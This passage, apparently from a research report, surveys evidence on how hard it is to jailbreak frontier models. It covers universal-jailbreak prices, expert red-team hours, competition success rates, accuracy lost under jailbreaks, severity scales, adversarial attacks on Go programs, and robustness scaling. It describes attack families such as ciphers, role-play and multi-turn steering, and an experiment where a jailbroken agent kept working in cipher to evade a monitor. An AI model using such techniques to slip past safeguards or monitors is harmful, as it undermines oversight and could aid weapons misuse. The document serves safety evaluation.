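Still, finding nothing on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is informative, because the same attacks worked so often on the other two models. Both the random search and the red-teamer's 500 combinations failed on them. The test conditions didn't favour them either, since the team ran both at a medium level of reasoning in the first stage, and models are generally easier to jailbreak when they reason less. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks, so the result doesn't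 depend on one lucky release from each company.

The prices for the weaker models may already be out of date. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, put Grok 4.5 last in F5's own security ranking in August and Claude Fable 5 first. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts a newer model, Grok 4.7, third with a security score of 93.31, against 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that $102 is a poor guess at the price of breaking Grok 4.7, although F5's test is different from FAR.AI's and so doesn't show that FAR.AI's search would now fail against Grok.

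### Why biology held

None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, although two had one in every other domain. The most likely reason is that all four developers filter biology requests heavily. Timm and colleagues also sent their requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the developer's system blocked one before the model generated an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's system blocked 97% of the technical biology requests and all of the plainly harmful ones, while Grok 4.5's blocked 81% and 83%, respectively. Neither system blocked any explosives or cyber requests, so an attacker in those domains had one fewer layer to get past.

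Filtering only some of the requests seems to help much less. Grok 4.5's system blocked 39% of the chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain to jailbreak by the formula. A system can also resist jailbreaks without blocking most plain requests. OpenAI's system blocked fewer than a fifth of the plain chemistry, radiological and nuclear, and explosives requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the search found no universal jailbreak in those domains.

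Two versions of Grok allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. SpaceXAI apparently improved its safeguards only in the domain where it tried hardest.

The zero in biology may be an undercount, though, because the grader did worst there, missing 33% of the real jailbreaks in the hand-labelled sample. If it missed a third of the successes of a jailbreak that worked on every request, the jailbreak would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The errors can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, and the problem still showed up in explosives, where the grader missed 27% of real jailbreaks. But some biology jailbreaks that fell just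 short of the threshold may have deserved to pass.

The hand-labelled sample included 60 real biology jailbreaks, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, so "held" also doesn't mean that no model gave a harmful answer.

### Hours of expert work

Davies reported that the time AISI's red team needed to break a model's safeguards had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours, a factor of about forty. He said he would have been very happy to hear of this increase six months earlier. The team had still broken every model it had ever tested.

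Safeguards also varied widely between companies at the same point in time. The team broke some developers' latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. The gap within one model was even larger, with safeguards against biological misuse taking about thirty times as long to break as those for other harmful subjects. Davies thinks this is why outsiders find the field hard to follow. A developer can truthfully report that a model is robust in biology, and users can post toxic output from the same model the next day.

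An expert's time reflects what a serious attacker would spend on a well-defended model more closely than a search fee does. It covers adaptive attacks, because an expert reads the model's answers and adjusts the attack. It also includes the work of inventing new techniques, which a random search through known ones cannot do. AISI's times come from people who know current defences well, since its team has worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its filters.

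But the seven-hour figure leaves out the two years AISI's team had already spent breaking models and developing its methods. A novice without that experience might need months, or might never succeed. The ten-minute figure may depend less on experience, since a beginner who had seen the same public attack might have been nearly as fast.

Davies said the attacking team also developed more sophisticated systems whenever defenders made progress. If the team that took seven hours was better than the one that took ten minutes, the later model was more than forty times as hard to break. But each model has only one recorded time, and finding a jailbreak involves a good deal of luck, so a second team might have needed three hours or twenty to break the later model.

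Multiplying hours by an hourly rate gives a rough cost in dollars. At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $700, several times the formula's price for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Two working weeks, a low estimate for the best-defended models of 2026, would cost $8,000. These sums assume that the attacker can hire the expert, and few people with these skills would knowingly help make a biological weapon. An attacker who lacks the skill and can't hire help may be unable to get the work done at any price.

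### How often attempts succeed

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its biology benchmark covers 54 models and uses both single messages and longer conversations. Attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, succeeded 2.9% of the time for biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in the same week, the rates were 6.2% and 5.7%.

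These rates are low per attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.971ⁿ, which passes one half at n = 24. With a 6.2% chance per attempt, it passes one half at n = 11. A casual user could send 24 messages in an hour, so a break rate of 2.9% does not by itself make a single harmful answer hard to get.

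A single success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. If 2.9% of attempts succeed, a harmful project that needs forty answers would take nearly 1,400 attempts on average, compared with perhaps fifty or sixty with a universal jailbreak. Almost all of the 1,400 would be failures that the developer could notice.

The independence assumption is unlikely to be true, because some requests are probably much harder than others. The most dangerous may be the hardest, in which case repeating them thousands of times might achieve nothing. The average can also hide a universal jailbreak. If one of 26 attacks works on 75% of requests and the others never work, the average success rate is 2.9%, the same as for GPT-6.2 Astra. The average could be the same if every attack worked occasionally, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the success rate of the best attack,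 as FAR.AI does.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break unnamed models. In the challenge held from 16 to 27 November 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Contestants could adapt their attacks to a model's answers, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were static.

In the tracker's totals, Gray Swan reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with 157,308 breaks (2.8%). These totals cover 26 models, not the 24 ranked in the November challenge, and count each user message as an attempt. The 2.8% is therefore an average over strong and weak models, and its closeness to GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in biology is a coincidence. All 19 of Gray Swan's challenges since September 2024 add up to 8.5 million conversations with 147 models.

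The number of people who succeeded may be more useful for judging real attackers. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (about 26%) broke a model at least once. The rest never did, even though they had chosen to spend time on this and could win prizes. Some surely gave up after a few messages. Even so, this fits FAR.AI's finding that skill matters a great deal, and it suggests that an average over everyone's attempts overstates what a typical person could do and understates what a talented one could.

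### Why the measures disagree

Cisco's success rates reached 88%, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the models it tested, partly because the attacks differed. Constantin reports that Cisco's researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions. FAR.AI left out attacks like these, in which later messages can depend on the model's earlier answers.

Differences in counting explain part of the gap between Cisco's 88% and Gray Swan's single-digit rates. Cisco allowed up to five turns per conversation. If each of five messages had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 14% of conversations would end in a break, which is still far below 88%. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of models, the skill of the attack and the standard for success. The 88% was also the highest rate among the several models Cisco tested, so it is weak evidence about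 the best-defended one.

Averages over many attacks can also hide a model's specific weaknesses. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026), a report on multi-turn attacks, found that models differed most in which strategies worked on them. For a given strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was about 80 to 89 percentage points. A model with a low average can therefore still be very vulnerable to one strategy, and an attacker only needs to find that one. The report also covers milder content, such as profanity and hate speech, so its overall success rates are weak evidence about weapons in particular.

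Settings that a user might barely notice can affect how easily a model is jailbroken as much as the choice of model does. Cisco found that turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points, with everything else the same. Two evaluators who test the same model, one with reasoning on and one with it off, could therefore reach opposite conclusions that are each correct for the setting tested.

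Other scores combine robustness with something else. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The index gives refusals more weight, but a cautious model can still score lower than a more permissive one. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86. One that refused 93% and answered 95% would score about 94, although it would give harmful answers seven times as often.

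That is a poor way to find out what an attacker would have to spend, though it is a sensible way to choose a model for a business, which is one of the index's purposes. Only one of the five tests in the index was built to check whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones later. The index also combines weapons and cyberattacks with self-harm and child safety, and a developer may protect against these very unevenly. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without any outer filters, since an attacker could do the same.

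Test results for hosted models also depend on which safeguards are active. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. With the full production safeguards, the model refused all of them. A report on only one of these tests would have made the same underlying model look either wide open or secure.

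The production result is the relevant one for judging how hard it is to break the safeguards. The result without the classifiers shows how much the early version depended on them. If an attacker had found a way past them, the model would have offered little further resistance on those requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

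A hosted model's defences can change without a new release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test that SecureBio now repeats regularly, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless questions to the most dangerous topics. Between early October and early November 2026, most models from ten developers behaved much the same, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. A change that lets through more harmless questions may also make harmful ones easier to disguise, so an October estimate of what it takes to break a model's safeguards might not hold in November, even if the model's name stays the same.

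## Checking what a jailbroken model can still do

An attacker with a working jailbreak may still get poor help. Many jailbreaks make a model decode a cipher, play a role or follow long and strange instructions while it answers, which can make the answers worse. FAR.AI's prices and AISI's hours cover only getting the model to answer. There is a gap between capability and protection only if the model also keeps its hazardous capability while jailbroken.

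### Questions with known answers

It is hard to measure what a jailbroken model can still do by asking it for bomb instructions. Few people could judge the quality of the instructions, and trying them out would be dangerous. Even an expert who found them poor couldn't tell whether the jailbreak had made them worse or whether the model couldn't have given better ones anyway.

Evaluators get around this by using questions with known answers. They ask each question normally and again through the jailbreak, then compare the model's accuracy. If A is the accuracy without the jailbreak and Aⱼ the accuracy with it, then:

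relative loss = (A − Aⱼ) / A

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked normally and 60 when jailbroken. Its accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points, and its jailbreak tax, the loss relative to its original accuracy, is 25%.

Multiple-choice tests can understate the tax because a model can get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. With those 25 subtracted, the model's score in the example falls from 55 to 35, a loss of 36%.

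### Losses of up to 92%

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school maths problems, and harder problems from maths competitions.

The team produced the refusals in three ways. They gave some models standing instructions not to discuss the subject, and trained others to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training. Because strange wording might make a problem harder, they also wrote versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

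The team then tried eight kinds of jailbreak, mostly on three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. The most damaging used a second model to keep rewriting the request until the target answered. It reduced the middle-sized Llama's accuracy on grade-school maths by 91%. That Llama normally solved 93.9% of the problems, so only about 8% of its jailbroken answers were right. The largest drop in any of the experiments was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

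The models lost little accuracy under other jailbreaks, in which the team told them to ignore the instruction to refuse, retrained them to answer, or filled the prompt with examples of compliance. So the refusal training hadn't destroyed the underlying knowledge, and the large losses came from particular attacks.

Nikolić and colleagues found that a jailbreak's success rate barely predicted its tax. They counted any answer in the requested format as a success, right or wrong, and calculated the tax only on those answers. An attacker cares about both numbers. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right, a jailbreak that works 99% of the time but cuts accuracy by 90%, to 9%, would yield about 9 correct answers per 100 questions. One that works only 20% of the time but doesn't reduce accuracy would yield 18. The second jailbreak's failures are also more convenient for the attacker, who can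 see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

Larger versions of Llama did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and harder problems did not consistently lead to larger losses. The rewriting attack reduced accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems and by even more on grade-school problems.

### Smaller losses in newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about size. The four authors, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. The five benchmarks consisted of harmless science questions, mainly in biology, and included the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test.

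Because a real attacker would try different ways of asking, Zhu and colleagues combined every jailbreak with ten prompting strategies, such as asking the model to decode the question first or to criticise its own answer, and kept the best score. They did the same when testing models without a jailbreak. No strategy was best more than about 20% of the time, so a test with a single fixed prompt would have made jailbroken models look weaker than they were.

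The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the average relative loss across all five benchmarks, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Mean relative loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
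| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Part of the fall from 33.1% to 7.7% comes from the reasoning setting, since the last two rows are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Most of the remaining 7.7% comes from one benchmark of multi-step DNA cloning problems, on which Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%.

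The accuracy a model keeps after a jailbreak matters more than the percentage it loses when judging the gap between dangerous capabilities and protection. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every benchmark when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks generally reduced a model's performance to about that of a model one or two steps less capable. If the weaker model already had a hazardous capability, the stronger one would still have it after a loss of that size.

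Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken mainly because they are better at reading ciphers. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that misreads a question is unlikely to answer it correctly, however much biology it knows. Jailbreaks without ciphers, such as role-play, lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably but the stronger models' much less. Wei and colleagues described mismatched generalisation, in which a model's ability to read encoded text extends beyond its safety training. The same ability helps a stronger model answer correctly once a jailbreak has succeeded.

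It is less clear why the larger Llamas showed no such improvement, though the attacks may explain it. If a second model rewrites a question and loses or distorts part of it, even a very capable target can't recover what is missing. Most of the jailbreaks in the Claude study left the question intact but wrapped it in code or instructions, which a better model can work through. The Llamas also belonged to one generation, while the Claude models covered several and the strongest could reason at length. Finally, the Claude study counted accuracy over all the questions, including any that the model failed to answer, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

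The 7.7% is an average over 28 jailbreaks, most of which an attacker would have no reason to use because they do not get past Anthropic's current filters. Some complicated ciphers often got past the filters but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest automated attack tested barely lowered accuracy on these questions, although it lowered accuracy much more on a longer task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak to make a model less dangerous.

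That conclusion seems right for question answering, but it is based on one company's models and on harmless questions. A model might do worse on harmful requests, for example if its safety training made it leave out part of an answer even when it didn't refuse.

### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a benchmark needed by comparing the models' scores when they answered immediately with their best scores when they could reason first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 on a set of biosecurity questions that mostly test recall. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions.

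One likely explanation is that small errors build up, although the study didn't test this. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. Accuracy on a one-step question then falls by about 2%. On a question with ten steps that must all be right, accuracy falls from about 90% to 74%, a relative loss of about 18%. Ciphers may also interfere with reasoning directly. Earlier work that the paper cites found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

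Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the request also tended to reduce the model's performance more (a rank correlation of 0.69), while how unusual the text looked had no clear effect of its own. Stronger filters could therefore help defenders by pushing attackers towards longer and more complicated disguises, but this would help little if even one short jailbreak got through.

The evidence that jailbreaking hurts performance more on tasks that require more reasoning is only suggestive, because it comes from just five benchmarks that also differ in other ways, such as question length. If the link holds, it matters most for long projects. A jailbroken model may still give an attacker an accurate fact but could perform far worse when asked to plan and carry out a cyberattack.

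Zhu and colleagues made a first attempt to measure what a jailbroken model can still do. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. The model worked as an agent, using tools and handing parts of each task to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, which would bring it down to about 35%. Individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

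The 40% could be too high or too low an estimate of a real attacker's loss. At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, where a monitor could easily have caught it. The team then told it to keep working in cipher, but even with the best cipher it did so in only about three quarters of its turns. Its accuracy might have fallen further if it had stayed hidden throughout. But the team had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose much less. The team attributes its strongest attack's poor result to a clash with the task's instructions, a problem an attacker could probably fix.

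Jailbreaking could greatly reduce a model's performance on agentic tasks, but developers can't yet rely on that. The most serious uses of models in cyberattacks involve many steps, so the best evidence there would come from running jailbroken models on the same simulated networks that evaluators use to test unguarded ones.

### How graders mistake bad answers for successes

Attack success rates are only as reliable as the grader used to measure them. Early tests often counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. A grader might look for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and mark everything else as a jailbreak, including answers that agree enthusiastically but then give only a history lesson or advice too general to help anyone.

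Better graders check whether an answer contains useful details. According to Zhu and colleagues, the StrongREJECT benchmark scored answers on how specific and convincing they were, and showed that many published attacks produced answers that technically complied but were worse than the model's ordinary ones. Another benchmark, HarmBench, used a trained classifier to judge whether an answer was actually harmful. FAR.AI's grader also applies this stricter standard, using a checklist of harmful details.

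A detailed answer can still be wrong, and a grader who relies on how specific it sounds or on a checklist may not notice. Nikolić and colleagues give a harmless example, a maths problem about how much more one worker had earned than another after 20 shipments. The model solved the ordinary version but refused the same problem when it was about smuggling. Under a jailbreak, it wrote out a detailed solution to the smuggling version but got 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. A grader without the answer key could easily have mistaken this for real help.

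A language model used as a grader may reward confident mistakes if it is weaker in the subject than the model it is grading. Human graders who aren't specialists can do the same, and specialists are scarce and expensive.

These errors probably hinder novices most, because an expert can discard the wrong answers and use the rest. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial got incorrect DNA sequences even without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak tax would add to such mistakes. A jailbreak that gives a trained attacker real help could therefore be almost useless to an amateur.

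A more reliable method would use two tests. The first would send harmful requests through a jailbreak and record how often the model gives specific, relevant answers. The second would send questions with known answers through the same jailbreak and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers could also give researchers access to versions without refusal training, to measure the loss on harmful tasks directly. This would work especially well in cybersecurity, where evaluators can run the code to see whether an attack works.

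### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Developers who receive a jailbreak report have to decide how urgent it is, and they often disagree with the people who found the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but contest their severity, and don't promise to act on any particular finding. A common severity scale would at least make clear what the two sides disagree about.

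The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal, as Ferreira reported, uses three criteria: capability gained, breadth and ease of deployment. Anthropic's earlier draft, which covers only cyber jailbreaks, describes such a scheme in more detail. It uses similar criteria and adds a fourth, how easily an attacker could find the technique. A grader adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

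In this draft, capability gain means what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same output would count as no gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. The score also drops if the output is unreliable and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work, so the draft accounts for the jailbreak tax at least indirectly.

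Ease of use concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak could greatly help professional hackers and still be very hard for them to reproduce. Graders can raise the final level above the calculated one but can never lower it. For example, they can raise it when a single output is so dangerous that it needs a response, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

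Two invented cases show how the Forum's three criteria can give the same jailbreak very different ratings. In the first, an experienced red-teamer spends three days persuading a model to explain one difficult step in making a toxin. The explanation is correct, but the approach fails on every other question. This jailbreak rates very low for breadth and low for ease of use. The capability gained is small for a novice who can't do the other steps, but could be large for a trained biochemist who was stuck on that one. The low ratings could also be misleading, because anyone can copy the explanation without using the model, and fixing the jailbreak won't remove those copies. Something like Anthropic's rule for dangerous single outputs seems necessary for such cases.

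In the second case, someone posts a universal jailbreak that works on 80% of cyber requests and that attackers can simply paste in. Suppose the model could complete 70 of 100 attack tasks without safeguards, and the jailbreak reduces its accuracy by a tenth. If the requests the jailbreak fails on are no more important than the rest, an attacker could complete about 50 of the tasks (100 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). The jailbreak rates high for breadth and ease of use regardless of what other tools the attacker has. If the attacker's next best tool completes 20 tasks, the jailbreak also rates high for capability gained. But if a model that anyone can download already completes the same 50, the jailbreak adds almost no capability, and the main danger is the downloadable model.

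## Whether more capable models become harder to jailbreak

More capable models may not become harder to jailbreak unless developers work to prevent jailbreaks. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where programs far stronger than any human keep losing to opponents that play badly.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest public Go program of its time, learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 GPU. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond in any position.

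The first attacker trained for 20.4 processor-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's total training time. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the patched KataGo found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the stones. Training this attacker took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the total used to train KataGo.

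More look-ahead made KataGo harder to beat, but the ring attack still won most games. It won 97.3% of them when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% at a million positions per move and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they don't win by being better at Go. People can also use the ring attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The attack took much more work to find than to reuse, much like a universal jailbreak that someone posts online.

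### Attempts to defend the Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, it won 47% of games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move.

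Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The original attacker never beat the resulting program, but further training, using 8% as much computing as the defence, raised the attacker's win rate to 92%. Another attacker found a new trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

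The team also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds, so that KataGo could learn from a wider range of attacks. The final version rarely lost to attackers from earlier rounds. But the last attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

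Finally, the team built a Go program on a different kind of neural network to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

These defences made attacks take more computing, but they couldn't stop attackers that trained against the defended program. The team found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that more efficient ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

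### What carries over to language models

Capability seemed especially likely to bring robustness in Go, partly because an attacker can only make legal moves. Great skill didn't remove simple weaknesses there, so it would be rash to assume that it will in a chatbot, which has to handle almost any text. The Go results also show the limits of static tests, since a defence that stops every known attack can still fail against a slight variation.

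The cost of attacking KataGo is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a hosted chatbot. Wang and colleagues could practise against a private copy of KataGo for as long as they liked. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot pays for each attempt and may lose their account, and the developer may fix the weakness overnight. Very few attackers could afford 14% of the computing used to train a leading language model. KataGo also had to reply to every move, whereas a chatbot can refuse, and its developer can put separate filters around it.

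The Go results show that high capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but capability may still help. Testing whether it does requires comparing models that differ in little besides capability.

### Larger models with the same training

FAR.AI ran such a test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). The team used Pythia, a family of language models that range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same training data and method. They turned the models into classifiers, for example to decide whether an email was spam, because a classifier's errors are easy to identify. The attacks added a short string of text that made the model change a correct answer.

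Increasing size alone made models harder to attack on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another even though it had over 50 times as many parameters. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

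An earlier account of the work, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, suggests that chance was part of the reason. Changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly different point late in a model's training, could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked, improved resistance much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round required more compute. They also resisted attacks better than smaller models did when the attack text appeared just before the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted attacks when the text appeared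 at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then compared what each side had to spend. Let D be the computing spent on adversarial training, and A the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results roughly follow:

A ∝ Dᵏ, with k < 1

If k were 0.5, a defender who used four times the resources would only force the attacker to use twice as much. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested, but larger models started from a better position, so the advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it.

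That is a long extrapolation from small classifiers, and Howe and colleagues tested only one defence. The results may apply more directly to a chatbot's filters, which are also classifiers, than to the chatbot itself.

More recent work on chatbots suggests that size does little to stop the attacks that need the least computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. An automated search that tests thousands of small changes to a prompt needed 20 times as much computing against the larger model. Ready-made templates, such as role-play and encoded text, needed only 2.8 times as much, and they still succeeded 94% of the time within ten tries, compared with 99% on the smaller model.

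Even the 20-fold increase may come mostly from the larger model being more expensive to run, and only a little from it being harder to fool. The search has to run the target model more than a hundred times per step, and a model about 15 times as large costs about 15 times as much to run. A sensible attacker would use the templates instead of this search.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at several stages of its training. Before it was trained as an assistant, the templates always worked within ten tries. After training on example conversations, they worked 50% of the time. This rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The model's size stayed the same, so the training must have caused these large changes in robustness.

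### When the attacker is also a model

Whether a jailbreak succeeds could depend on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with language models in both roles. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, including leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four adaptive methods that imitate human persuasion on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each.

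Stronger models were better attackers, and their success rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and technology, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. Stronger models were also harder to jailbreak, especially once they outscored the best attacker.

The team modelled success as a function of the difference between the two scores. With logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the typical target follows:

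logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

To forecast how often human attackers will succeed, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. Their formula then predicts that the person will succeed on 64% of requests against a target model that scores 80%, 30% against one that scores 90%, 11% at 95% and 2% at 98%. On this forecast, people will gradually lose the ability to jailbreak new models by hand.

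The forecast holds the attacker's ability fixed, but real attackers can use better models too. If the target scores 98% and the attacker uses a model that scores 95%, predicted success rises from 2% to 8%. If the attacker's model matches the target, predicted success is 31%, however capable they both are. How hard a model is to jailbreak would then depend on how far attackers' models lag behind it. As Panfilov and colleagues also point out, older systems would become easier to jailbreak as better open-weight models came out.

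Human attackers may also do better than their assumed exam score would predict. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't fully capture how a human attacker learns from experience and can reuse a trick across requests. A model trained to attack could also be much better at it than its exam score would predict. The forecast is least reliable for the most capable models, because their scores are close to the exam's maximum, where a rise from 95% to 98% cuts the predicted success rate by about four fifths.

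Four early versions of Meta's Llama were far more robust to jailbreaks than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training. Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the smaller Llama 3 appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models scored higher on the exam but lost this extra robustness, so they were easier to jailbreak relative to their capability.

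### Public competitions

Large competitions test leading models against people who change tactics. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI invited people to attack 22 models working as agents, such as a shopping assistant or a medical clerk with access to patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to break its rules on every type of task.

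More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, but the relationship was weak. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. Newer models were not noticeably more robust than older ones.

This result seems to contradict Panfilov and colleagues, but they included models with as few as a billion parameters, while the competition compared only leading models of one period. A relationship that is obvious between tiny and leading models can disappear among leading models alone, where differences in training matter more. The competition's attackers were also people, who could switch strategy and had prize money as a reason to keep trying.

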